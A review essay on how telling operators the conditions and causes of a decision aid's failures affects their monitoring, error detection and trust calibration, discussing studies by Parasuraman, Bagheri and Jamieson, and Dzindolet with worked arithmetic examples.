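# Telling Operators When and Why a Decision Aid Fails

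## How decision aids fail in predictable conditions and what operators can be told

A decision aid is a system that detects, diagnoses or recommends something while a person remains responsible for checking it or making the decision. A kitchen smoke detector is a familiar example. Its makers set it to respond to small amounts of smoke because a missed fire does far more harm than a needless alarm, so it also goes off over burnt toast. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, cites it as an aid that people come to think unreliable and stop heeding. Yet most households know that the false alarms happen when somebody is cooking, so they have reason to take an alarm at three in the morning with the stove off more seriously than one at dinner time. A person who knew only that the detector is often wrong would have no grounds for treating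 the two differently.

Pipeline controllers face the same problem, with more serious consequences. On 25 July 2010 Line 6B, a 30-inch crude oil pipeline, ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, while the control room of its operator, Enbridge, was finishing a scheduled shutdown. The staff attributed the resulting alarms to column separation, which Michigan Public (2012) describes as an air bubble in the line, and believed more pumping pressure would fix it. They restarted the line twice, pumping oil into the broken pipe for an hour the first time and for at least 45 minutes the second. Canada's National Energy Board puts the spill at about 3.2 million litres. The staff's explanation was plausible. Inside Climate News, in *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, counted three column separations on the line in the previous 12 months, and Kuprewicz, a safety expert it interviewed, estimated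 that 99 in 100 alarms are false. Knowing why an aid errs can help operators discount false alarms, but it can just as easily lead them to explain away a real one, as the controllers did here.

An aid fails when it misses something, raises a false alarm, gives wrong advice or does not do its task. A failure condition is a recognisable circumstance in which the aid errs more often than usual, such as cooking for a smoke detector. The failure cause is the reason for the error. In this example, the sensor reacts to smoke from a pan much as it does to smoke from a burning sofa. Overall reliability is the share of cases an aid gets right across all conditions. Context-related reliability is the share it gets right within one condition, and it can differ widely from overall reliability.

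Operators can over-rely on a decision aid, following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. Much of the literature calls these errors "misuse" and "disuse". *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers might have brought.

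Complacency is the narrower problem of checking an automated task less often than its failure rate warrants, and so missing failures. Someone who rarely checks a system that rarely fails may be dividing attention sensibly, an argument Lee and See credit to Moray, but will still miss an occasional failure. Missed failures alone therefore don't prove complacency. This makes it harder to interpret a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people doing several tasks at once missed failures of highly reliable automation.

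### Four kinds of information, three outcomes

The least one can tell operators is that the aid can fail. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, the researchers made one group of participants aware that system errors occur. This warning gives operators a reason to check the aid, and an overall reliability figure, such as "80% correct", adds how often it is right, but neither indicates where errors are likely.

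Failure conditions are the situations in which an aid errs. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) taught half of their participants in which situations a route-recommending tool was reliable. A failure cause is the reason the errors happen. Dzindolet and colleagues, for example, gave users a reason why a target-detection aid might err.

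Experimenters often fail to separate the conditions under which an aid fails from the causes of its failure. Operators can apply a condition as a rule of thumb ("double-check it when someone is cooking") without understanding why it holds. If they are told a cause, they have to work out the conditions themselves, but the cause may cover circumstances that no designer thought to list. Woroch and colleagues trained operators on both how the tool produced its recommendations and when to believe them, so any benefit could come from either.

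Experiments on such information look for effects on monitoring, error detection and trust. Researchers with eye-trackers measure monitoring by the mean time between fixations on the same display area, where a shorter time means closer monitoring. Those without eye-trackers count clicks or seconds, which can lead to opposite conclusions about how carefully people check. In one task of *Check the box!*, the group warned of errors spent 121 seconds on average on one level of the information, against 234 for the control group, but clicked there slightly more often (33 times against 28).

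Error detection needs some care too. An operator who hears that an aid misses targets may simply start saying "target" more often, which catches more of the missed ones and also produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Write HR for the hit rate (the share of real targets the person calls targets), FAR for the false alarm rate (the share of non-targets the person calls targets), and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

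sensitivity: d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

bias: c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Bartlett and McCarley (2017) explain in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that a d′ of 0 is chance performance and a d′ of 5 is close to perfect, while a negative c means a person says "target" readily and a positive c means the person is reluctant to. Information that changes only c has changed how readily the operator says "target" without improving the operator's ability to tell targets from non-targets.

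Researchers usually measure trust with ratings. A higher rating is an improvement only if the aid is reliable enough to justify it, so the measure that matters is trust calibration, or how closely a person's trust in an aid matches its reliability.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An aid labels parcels as safe or suspect. Of 400 parcels, 300 are normally packed and 100 are densely packed. The aid is right on 95% of the normal parcels but only 35% of the dense ones. An inspector working alone is right on 75% of each kind.

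| Who decides | Right on 300 normal parcels | Right on 100 dense parcels | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 225 | 75 | 300 (75%) |
| Aid, always followed | 285 | 35 | 320 (80%) |
| Aid on normal parcels, inspector on dense ones | 285 | 75 | 360 (90%) |

The aid makes 80 errors, and 65 of them (81%) are in the dense quarter of the parcels. An inspector with time to re-examine 100 parcels would see 20 of the aid's errors on average by choosing parcels at random, and 65 by choosing the dense ones. Telling inspectors where the aid tends to fail would therefore help them monitor it. For decisions, the gain is ten percentage points, from 80% to 90%.

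The ten-point gain rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that the inspector always recognises a dense parcel. If half of them pass for normal and the inspector follows the aid on those, the total falls to 85%. The second is that dense parcels are no harder for the inspector than normal ones. Conditions that defeat a machine often make the job harder for a person too, and if the inspector manages only 50% on dense parcels, the total is about 84%. Some experiments now include this link. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, in which people used automated advice to steer ships clear of collisions, made the advice wrong more often on harder problems because real aids plausibly behave that way. An inspector may also be so alarmed by the 35% figure that he or she ignores the aid altogether, in which case the total is 75%, lower than for someone who was told nothing and followed the aid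 blindly.

### Told only that the aid is 80% reliable

If the inspector knows only the aid's overall accuracy, the best simple policy is to follow the aid every time and be right 80% of the time.

Woroch and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Wiegmann (2002) in which some participants instead agreed with the aid about as often as it was said to be correct, so they agreed with an 80% aid on roughly 80% of trials. This habit, which psychologists call probability matching, feels proportionate but makes people less accurate than always agreeing would. In a two-choice task, disagreeing with the aid means giving the opposite answer, which is right only when the aid is wrong. If the 80% of trials on which a person agrees fall at random, the person is right 68% of the time, with 64% from agreeing with a correct aid (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% from disagreeing with a mistaken one (0.2 × 0.2).

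For an aid with reliability r and a person who agrees with it on a random share p of trials, accuracy is

p·r + (1 − p)(1 − r).

Whenever the aid's reliability r is above one half, expected accuracy rises steadily with p, the rate at which the operator agrees with the aid, so the best p is 1. Matching (p = r) lowers accuracy by (2r − 1)(1 − r) compared with always agreeing, which is 12 percentage points at 80% reliability and 6 at 93%. The loss peaks at 75% reliability, which is within the range typical of imperfect aids. In Swanson's account of the same experiment, which fits this arithmetic, participants who agreed most of the time scored about as well as the 80% aid and better than those who agreed less.

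The 68% applies to people who have only the aid to go on. Bartlett and McCarley cite Wiegmann's experiment as one where operators had no access to the raw data. Their formal model of matching differs for that reason, and operators who do not defer to the aid use their own judgement instead. For the parcel inspector this gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 75% = 79%. Matching therefore lowers accuracy by 12 points for somebody who sees only the aid's recommendation, but by just one point for an inspector who can also see the parcel and is almost as accurate as the aid.

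People who have their own evidence can still use an aid poorly. Bartlett and McCarley had participants judge whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange (the split was 52 to 48) with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how a person might combine the two judgements, from ideal weighting of the evidence down to settling disagreements by coin flip. Performance came closest to the two least efficient models.

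Woroch and colleagues concluded that operators should be told reliability in words, not numbers. I would be quite cautious about this inference, but the parcels example allows a direct check. Suppose the inspector knows the aid's reliability in each condition and matches it blindly, agreeing with the aid on a random 95% of normal parcels and a random 35% of dense ones. The inspector's accuracy is then 90.5% on normal parcels and 54.5% on dense ones, or 81.5% overall.

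That is better than the 68% from matching on the overall figure, and slightly better than the 80% from following the aid every time. The problem in Wiegmann's experiment may have been less with numbers in general than with a number that averages over everything the operator could have used.

### What trust has to track

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about an aid shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the intention to rely on the aid. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can keep that intention from leading to reliance. A disclosure can therefore raise trust ratings without changing behaviour, or change behaviour without affecting the ratings.

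Besides calibration, they ask that trust have resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in what the aid can do produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the aid (functional specificity) or to a particular moment and situation (temporal specificity). The parcel inspector who trusts the aid "80%" on every parcel is perfectly calibrated on average, so average trust ratings would not reveal a problem. But the inspector's trust has no temporal specificity, and is too low on normal parcels and far too high on dense ones.

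Lee and See also divide the information that trust is based on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers intended it for. Reliability figures, overall or by condition, are performance information, and the cause of a failure is process information. People infer one kind from another, so an operator who understands the process can estimate performance in an untested situation.

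Their review contains some evidence that errors reduce trust and reliance less when they are predictable. In studies of process control, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault with a constant error, and Riley found that people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Riley's finding can be read as a success or a warning, depending on whether the reliance was justified.

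Distrust also sustains itself, because an operator who distrusts an automatic controller switches it off and then doesn't see any later performance that might change their mind. Telling operators where an aid works well is one of the few ways others can interrupt this cycle. Lee and See therefore advise designers to show how past performance depends on the situation, and trainers to teach how situations affect what the automation can do. Their stated aim is appropriate trust, which will sometimes mean that operators trust the automation less.

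### Failures that come with a condition, and failures that don't

This advice is useful only if an aid's failures follow a pattern. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) reviewed commercial aviation accidents and classified the ways automation fails. Elementary automation failures are isolated losses of a component or function, caused by a power cut, a programming error or broken hardware. Systemic automation failures occur when a situation disrupts the functions that support the automation, as when sensors fed false information to automated systems on the Boeing 737 MAX and on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. Human-automation interaction breakdowns come from a poor fit between design and user, such as hidden modes of operation or misleading advice. Skraaning and Jamieson classify human and organisational slips, such as accidentally switching a system off, separately.

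Systemic failures are promising ones to tell operators about, because they are triggered by situations that designers can often identify. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experimenters had concentrated almost entirely on elementary failures, which participants experience as a sudden and unexplained loss of function. That claim was too broad for driving research, where Kanaan and Donmez (2024) classified 82 studies under interaction breakdowns. However, they found only two with systemic failures, so researchers do seem to have neglected those.

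The taxonomy drew considerable criticism. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary scheme based on the distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based performance. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that the concept of automation failure has limits once the system is defined to include people and organisations. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, urged human factors specialists to focus on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including in accidents where the automation performed as designed. Others objected that the categories overlap and do not predict how operators' responses would differ between kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had meant to help experimenters build realistic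 scenarios. That is a fair reply, but the objection about prediction still applies to disclosure. The taxonomy identifies failures that have a describable trigger, but whether describing the trigger helps anyone has to be tested separately.

Most experiments cannot test the effect of telling operators when and why an aid fails, because they scatter a fixed number of failures at random through the session. In a simulated air traffic task, for example, the aid misses some aircraft conflicts and catches others, with no difference between them that participants could see. How often the aid fails is then all that participants can learn about its reliability, and all that experimenters can truthfully tell them. Operators in aviation and defence, by contrast, work with automation whose reliability shifts with the context, and with practice they learn to anticipate when they will have to step in.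 Jamieson has acknowledged random placement as a limitation of several of his own experiments. The one he ran with Bagheri in 2004 is an exception.

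## Bagheri and Jamieson: engine monitors told when the automation is less reliable

In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) report that operators caught more of an automated monitor's failures when they had information about how its reliability depends on context. They compared these operators with people in earlier experiments who had received no information about reliability, rather than with a randomised control group, so the strength of the evidence depends on those earlier experiments.

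Bagheri and Jamieson used a computer-based flight simulation called the Multi-Attribute Task battery (MATB), in which a participant does three equally important jobs at once. The participant keeps an aircraft inside a rectangle in the middle of the display with a joystick, pumps fuel from supply tanks to keep the main tanks topped up, and watches four engine gauges for abnormal readings, which come at random times. The automation normally resets an abnormal gauge, and the participant has to step in only when it doesn't.

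The automation fails in this task by omission and gives no warning, so the only sign is a pointer that stays where it shouldn't. Participants busy with the joystick can miss the whole episode, and even those who glance at the gauge at the right moment may have to look again to be sure the pointer isn't about to return to normal.

### The 1993 experiments on complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put 40 people through four 30-minute sessions on this kind of simulation, in two experiments. For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the failures when reliability varied and 33% when it was constant, a difference that emerged after about 20 minutes.

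When the gauges were the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, and it no longer mattered whether reliability varied. They missed failures when they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel tanks, and Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to complacency.

Complacency concerns how people divide their attention, but the 1993 evidence for it was mainly that participants missed failures. The experimenters informally watched video of participants' eyes and saw no systematic difference in scanning between the groups. They also suggested that trust might rise and fall as the automation succeeded and failed, but reported no measure of it. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with an eye-tracker and trust ratings to fill these gaps.

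### The 2004 replication

Bagheri and Jamieson reported the experiment in the conference proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004), *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*. They recruited 24 people who had never used the simulation and randomly assigned six to each of four groups. They chose the sample size from a power analysis of the 1993 data. After ten minutes of training, everyone completed four 30-minute sessions, which they analyzed as 12 ten-minute blocks. Each block contained 16 gauge malfunctions. At 87.5% reliability, the automation corrected 14 of them and left two to the participant. At 56.25%, it corrected nine and left seven.

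| Group (six people each) | Reliability | Failures per block | Failures in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 87.5% throughout | 2 | 24 |
| Constant low | 56.25% throughout | 7 | 84 |
| Variable, high first | 87.5% and 56.25% in alternate blocks | 2 or 7 | 54 |
| Variable, low first | 56.25% and 87.5% in alternate blocks | 7 or 2 | 54 |

The experimenters told participants that the automation would sometimes fail to correct a malfunction, but not how often or when. Participants had ten seconds to respond to each failure. If they did not respond in time, the computer recorded a miss and reset the gauge, with no indication that they had missed a failure.

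The constant-high group detected fewer failures than any other group. People tend to miss rare signals, so Bagheri and Jamieson tested whether this was simply because these participants had fewer failures to detect. They compared the group with the two variable groups in high-reliability blocks only, which also contained two failures each. The variable groups still did much better (p < .001). In the low-reliability blocks, the constant and variable groups did not differ significantly, though the constant-low group did worse in 11 of the 12 blocks.

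In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues had found that people did about equally badly under constant low and constant high reliability, but in Bagheri and Jamieson's Toronto study the constant-low group performed about as well as the variable groups. Bagheri and Jamieson called this their most perplexing observation. They thought a difference in procedure probably explained it, because they had not been able to obtain every detail of the original protocol.

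#### Where participants looked

Bagheri and Jamieson used an eye-tracker that recorded gaze position 30 times a second to calculate the mean time between fixations on each of the three task areas. For the gauges, this time was significantly longer in the constant-high group than in any other, contrary to the impression from the 1993 videos. People who went longer between looks at the gauges also caught fewer failures (r = −0.57), with looking frequency accounting for about a third of the variation in detection.

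That correlation needs caution because it pools all four groups. One group had both the longest gaps and the worst detection, which would produce a strong correlation even if looking habits made no difference within a group. The correlation also uses only 189 of the 288 observations that 24 people and 12 blocks would give, so about a third of the eye data was apparently unusable. Its direction is hardly surprising, though, because participants had to see a gauge to know that it had failed.

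The constant-high group's gaps grew over the first three blocks and then shrank towards those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which they thought should set in after a long spell with highly reliable automation. But their analysis found no significant interaction between group and block, so it gives no firm evidence that the gaps changed differently in the constant-high group than in the others. With six people per group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Even so, the pattern is a weak basis for the paper's main argument against complacency.

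The constant-high group looked at the gauges less, but the groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management. One might expect the constant-high group to do better on those tasks if its members had used the attention they saved sensibly. The groups were small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

#### What they said about trust

Participants rated their trust in the automation on a ten-point scale after each session. The ratings did not differ significantly between groups, which Bagheri and Jamieson took as a further sign that overtrust might not explain the poor monitoring. But the test had a power of only 0.3, so it would have missed a real difference about seven times in ten.

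Participants who rated their trust in the automation higher detected fewer failures (r = −0.39) and left longer gaps between looks at the gauges (r = 0.34). Trust may have made them less careful, but poor monitoring may also have kept their trust high, because participants who missed a failure never found out about it and so had less reason to distrust the automation. The ratings were collected at the end of each half-hour session, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

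The constant-high group was also the least confident in its monitoring, although the overall difference between groups fell just short of significance (p = .06). Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that these participants suspected they were missing failures, because they knew the automation was imperfect but very rarely saw it fail. This could explain why they began to look more often. If they realized they were missing failures but could not tell when, information about failure conditions might have been especially useful to them.

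### When a missed failure is evidence of complacency

In their replication, Bagheri and Jamieson took their standard for complacency from Neville Moray's papers of 2000 (with Toshiyuki Inagaki) and 2003. By that standard, missed failures alone don't prove complacency. An experimenter has to show that people looked less often than the optimal sampling rate, which best balances the time and effort of looking against the harm of missing something.

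Suppose that a failure stays visible for ten seconds and that one look is enough to notice it. Someone who looks at the gauges every T seconds, where T is at least ten, will catch 10/T of the failures. On these assumptions, a person who catches 82% of failures looks about every 12 seconds, and one who catches 33% looks about every 30. Looking every 30 seconds therefore misses two failures in three, though it does not sound like gross neglect from someone who is also flying and managing fuel.

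To find the best interval, let each look cost c in lost performance on the other tasks, and let each missed failure cost L. With f failures in a 600-second block, the total cost per block is

600c/T + fL(1 − 10/T) = fL + (600c − 10fL)/T.

Because T appears only in the last term, the operator's best policy is to look every ten seconds and catch every failure if L is more than 60c/f, and not to look at all if L is less. Catching every failure takes 60 looks a block, which is 30 looks for each failure at 87.5% reliability (f = 2) and about nine at 56.25% (f = 7).

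So if missing a failure is more than 30 times as bad as having to look once, the best interval between looks is ten seconds at both levels of reliability. If it is between nine and 30 times as bad, the operator should monitor the unreliable automation but not the reliable automation. In that range, an operator who missed every failure of the reliable automation would be behaving optimally.

Between the March 2004 replication and the October context experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson built a fuller model of this trade-off in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). The model's optimal strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, as in the first of the two cases above. When they applied the model to their earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others but became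 more efficient over time. They judged this improvement inconsistent with the idea that complacency caused the group's poor monitoring.

That conclusion seems too generous to the participants. Moray's criterion is how often a person looks relative to the optimum, not whether the person is improving. If the optimum is the same for every group, and one group looks at the gauges much less often and does worse as a result, then that group was probably under-sampling, at least in the early blocks. The improvement does count against the idea that people start out vigilant and drift into neglect as the automation keeps working.

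The model also implies that perfectly efficient monitors would gain nothing from knowing when the automation is less reliable, because they should look at the gauges equally often whatever the reliability. Such information can help only people who fall short of the optimum, as the constant-high group apparently did, or who can't look as often as the optimum requires.

### Telling operators about context

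In the October paper, Bagheri and Jamieson gave operators information about "the context-related nature of automation reliability" and compared the results with those of previous experiments. The abstract reports that failure detection increased significantly under constant, highly reliable automation, where people had previously done worst. They tentatively attribute the increase to a more efficient division of attention, which "appeared to be" the result of a better understanding of how the automation behaved. The abstract gives no detection rates, sample size or fixation data, and does not describe the contexts or quote the wording operators saw.

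The proposed mechanism is at least arithmetically sound. In an invented example, an operator can spare 30 looks at the gauges in a ten-minute block, and 80% of the failures occur during a recognisable condition that takes up a quarter of the time.

| How the 30 looks are used | Gap in the risky quarter | Gap in the rest | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 50% |
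| Half in the risky quarter | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 87% |

The operator catches 87% of the failures instead of 50% by shifting looks to the risky condition, without looking more often overall. The mean time between fixations over the whole block is 20 seconds in both rows. An experimenter who reported only that average would conclude that the information had no effect on monitoring, so the time between fixations has to be calculated separately for the risky condition and the rest of the block.

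It is less obvious how this mechanism could work under constant reliability, because no block is riskier than another. Operators could shift their checks to riskier moments only if the failures within each block coincided with something they could recognise. Otherwise the information must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making operators check more often throughout.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

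Comparing a new group with participants from an earlier experiment is reasonable when the earlier result is stable, but this one was not. Detection in the constant-low condition was about as poor as in constant-high in 1993, but as good as in the variable conditions in 2004, even though Bagheri and Jamieson had done everything they could to keep the procedure the same. If unknown differences in procedure can change one condition's result that much, a difference between two experiments is not strong evidence that the information caused it. Bagheri and Jamieson could presumably reproduce their own procedure more closely than Parasuraman's, so the problem is smaller if they relied mainly on their own replication. But the replication had groups of six, so one or two unusually careful or careless people could change a group's average a lot.

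A separate problem is that telling someone when an automated system is less reliable also tells them to expect failures. They may then check more often in every condition, without using the information about conditions. The participants in the replication already knew that the automation would sometimes fail, so the context information must have added something to that warning. But it could still have worked by making them think failures were frequent enough to worry about.

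The replication suggests that a general expectation of failure could be enough to improve detection. The variable groups had been told nothing about reliability, yet they caught more failures than the constant-high group even in blocks where the automation was equally reliable. They had dealt with seven failures in every other block and may have kept checking out of caution. If that expectation can raise detection so much, an improvement after a briefing doesn't show that operators understood the conditions described to them.

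Detection rates also don't show what operators did when nothing had failed. In this task, a person could catch every failure by correcting each abnormal gauge as soon as it appeared, without waiting to see whether the automation would correct it. Operators who did this would be doing the automation's job themselves, and the replication doesn't report the number of unnecessary interventions, which would reveal it. A briefing that made people suspicious could encourage this strategy, and the higher detection rate would make the briefing look successful.

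A better test would randomly assign people to at least three groups. The first would be told only that the automation can fail, the second would also be told how often it fails overall, and the third would be told both the overall rate and the conditions in which it fails. Any advantage of the third group over the second would then come from knowing the conditions. If that knowledge guided attention, the eye-tracker should show shorter gaps between looks in the risky conditions and the same or longer gaps elsewhere, whereas general suspicion would shorten the gaps everywhere. The air traffic study by Woroch and colleagues came closer to this design because it had an untrained comparison group.

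The October experiment is therefore best read as a promising first result. Bagheri and Jamieson had identified a group of people who looked at the gauges too rarely and, by their own ratings, doubted that they were catching everything. Giving them information about context was a sensible remedy to try, and detection improved. It is still unclear how much of the improvement came from that information and how much came from the reminder that the automation fails.

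### Army aviators on the same task battery

Two recent studies by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory used a modified MATB with qualified Army aviators, who averaged more than 2,000 flight hours. Neither study tested telling operators when the automation is likely to err, though both are similar enough that readers could mistake them for later tests of this.

The larger one, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, gave 24 aviators automation that could take over any of four tasks. It compared an "opaque" display with a "transparent" one, which added a panel showing an estimate of the pilot's workload and the thresholds at which the system would recommend or make a change of control. The panel showed when the automation would switch on, but not when it would be wrong. The experimenters held the automation's reliability at 80% for three of the tasks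 and 85% for tracking in every condition, so there was no less reliable condition to tell pilots about. They also made some of the errors obvious on purpose, for example by playing static when the automation chose the wrong radio channel. The study measured workload, situation awareness (how well the pilots understood what was going on) and trust, but not how many automation errors the pilots caught.

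The report's summary nonetheless concludes that the transparent display increased workload and made system monitoring worse, and it recommends opaque displays by default. The report's own table of averages is hard to reconcile with this. System-monitoring scores averaged about 67 with the transparent display and 65 with the opaque one, multitasking efficiency was also higher with the transparent display, and pilots rated their workload almost the same with both on a standard questionnaire. The summary also reports better projection, the ability to anticipate what will happen next, with the opaque display, but average projection scores were 0.63 with the transparent display and 0.29 with the opaque one. Unless these discrepancies can be explained, the study is poor evidence that extra information overloads operators. Even if the summary is right, its conclusion concerns information that competes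 for attention during the task, and a briefing beforehand adds nothing to the display.

The smaller study did vary reliability. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable. The training covered the tasks, the workload ratings and the automation controls, and the procedure as described doesn't include telling the aviators which trials were which. The aviators used the automation about equally often at both levels, and their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it. They could feel their workload, however, and accepted more of the system's prompts to switch automation on when it was higher.

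Five minutes is a short time to notice a 20-point difference in reliability while doing four tasks. The aviators may also have had good reason to use the automation at either level, since trials with more automation had better overall scores. But the result resembles the one from Toronto, where trust ratings after two hours with automation that was right 56% of the time did not differ significantly from those for automation that was right 88% of the time. In both experiments, people had to infer reliability from what they noticed while busy with something else.

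## Dzindolet and colleagues: users told why a target-detection aid might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied people who saw their aid make mistakes, whereas people monitoring engines in the Toronto replication could miss a failure and never learn of it. In three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, they found that people who had seen errors distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Knowing the reason raised both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted", so this kind of explanation can also do harm.

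### The search for a camouflaged soldier

The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. Unlike the engine monitors, who had divided their attention between three jobs, these students had only one job and could see the evidence for themselves, so they had a chance to notice when the aid was wrong.

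In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, an earlier study with slides of the same terrain, 91 students judged 226 slides, either alone or with an aid that was correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance whatever the aid's reliability, with rates of 27% and 13%. The first rate is presumably a share of the slides the aid got wrong and the second a share of those it got right, because the three aids would be wrong on only 25% of all slides on average, and people can over-rely on an aid only when it is wrong.

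A higher rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes. If both rates held at every level of reliability, a student with the 90% aid would accept about six of its 23 errors and reject about 26 of its 203 correct answers. With the 60% aid, the student would accept about 24 errors and reject about 18 correct answers. The two kinds of mistake would be equally common at a reliability of about 68%, and above that students would make more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Some of the 27% is probably not over-reliance, since a student who ignores the aid may get some of the same slides wrong.

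In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues studied how people decide whether to rely on an aid in a visual detection task. Their explanation centred on the aid's perceived utility, which Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, describes as a comparison of how reliable the aid seems with how reliable users think they would be alone. A user may therefore reject a good aid because it seems worse than it is or because the user is overconfident. Explaining the aid's errors addresses only the first problem.

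Nearly 275 students took part in one of the three 2002 experiments, which also compared reliance on automated aids with reliance on human ones. The students tended to rely on themselves. They said they favoured the automated aid over the human one, but they were more likely to reject the automated aid when they should have used it. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that this mismatch arises because people expect automation to be nearly perfect. They would therefore rate a machine highly in advance but judge its mistakes more harshly than a human partner's, since they expect people to make mistakes.

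### Trust after visible errors, with and without a reason

Dzindolet and colleagues report that students in their 2003 studies initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, the students came to distrust even the reliable aids.

The students had reason to lose some trust, because they had initially trusted the aid without seeing it perform, and its errors gave them real information about it. Their mistake was to then distrust even reliable aids. This is a failure of trust calibration, which a disclosure could in principle correct by helping people tell good aids from poor ones.

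The explanation did not do that. It increased trust and reliance, including where the aid did not deserve them. To see what this does to accuracy, let u be the share of slides the student gets right alone, r the share the aid gets right, and q the share of disagreements in which the student gives way to the aid. When the two agree, it makes no difference which of them the student follows. If the disagreements in which the student gives way fall at random, accuracy is

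(1 − q)u + q·r = u + q(r − u).

Raising q therefore raises the student's accuracy if the aid is better than the student, and lowers it if the aid is worse. Suppose a student is right 80% of the time and an explanation raises q from 30% to 60%. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the student's accuracy rises from 83% to 86%. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, it falls from 77% to 74%.

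An explanation that raises reliance on every aid increases trust, but whether that is an improvement depends on facts about the aid that the explanation leaves out. A calibrating explanation would raise q for the 90% aid and lower it for the 70% aid. The abstract of the 2003 paper gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell from it whether the explanation helped users of good aids more than it hurt users of poor ones.

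Relying more on an inferior aid could still be sensible if users do so selectively, like the parcel inspector who followed the aid only on normal parcels. Suppose half of the slides contain tree shadows that an aid mistakes for soldiers. The aid is right 45% of the time on those slides and 95% of the time on the rest, or 70% overall. A student who is right 80% of the time on both halves is better than this aid, but would be right 87.5% of the time by following it only on the slides without such shadows.

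Knowing why a poor aid errs can therefore justify relying on it more, but the overall rate of reliance doesn't show whether users are being selective. To find out, an experimenter would need to count how often users agree with the aid separately for slides with and without the misleading feature. Dzindolet and colleagues describe the extra trust as unwarranted, which suggests that their students used the explanation more as a general recommendation of the aid than as a guide to particular slides.

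### How a reason might protect trust

Oduor explains the reasoning behind these studies, drawing on a 2001 paper by Pomranky, Dzindolet and Peterson. People have a schema, or mental template, of automation as reliable and accurate. Psychologists have found that people tend to remember information that conflicts with a schema, so users remember the aid's errors better than its correct answers, which only confirm what they assumed. Over a long session, they lose track of how often the aid has been right and come to underestimate it. Oduor concludes that people need advice or feedback as prominent as the errors to offset this effect.

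Knowing why the aid errs could make each error seem limited to certain conditions. If a student knows that shadows confuse the aid, and it reports a soldier where there was only a shadow, the error is no reason to doubt the aid on a slide without shadows. A student with no explanation has to treat the same error as evidence about the aid's reliability on every slide.

A simple calculation shows how this could produce both the benefit and the harm that Dzindolet and colleagues found. Suppose people judge the aid's reliability from a mental tally of its right and wrong answers, but give each error more or less weight than each success. The figures below are invented.

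| Weight given to each error | How reliable a 90% aid seems | How reliable a 70% aid seems |
|---|---|---|
| Three times a success | 75% | 44% |
| The same as a success | 90% | 70% |
| Half a success | 95% | 82% |

Students who think they are right 80% of the time on their own will reject both aids if errors stand out as in the top row, even though one of the aids is better than they are. If an explanation leads them to excuse errors, as in the bottom row, they will accept both. They make the right decision about each aid only in the middle row. A reason for an error may lower the weight people give it, but not necessarily to the correct level.

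Giving a reason might also have increased trust without changing how users thought about particular errors. Like Bagheri and Jamieson's information about context, the reason warned users that the aid would make mistakes, and a user who expects mistakes is not disillusioned by them. Or students may have trusted the aid more because its designers seemed to understand it well enough to name its weaknesses. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by telling some participants only that the aid makes mistakes, and giving others a plausible cause unrelated to its actual errors. If the irrelevant cause restored as much trust as the true one, people would not be using the content of the explanation.

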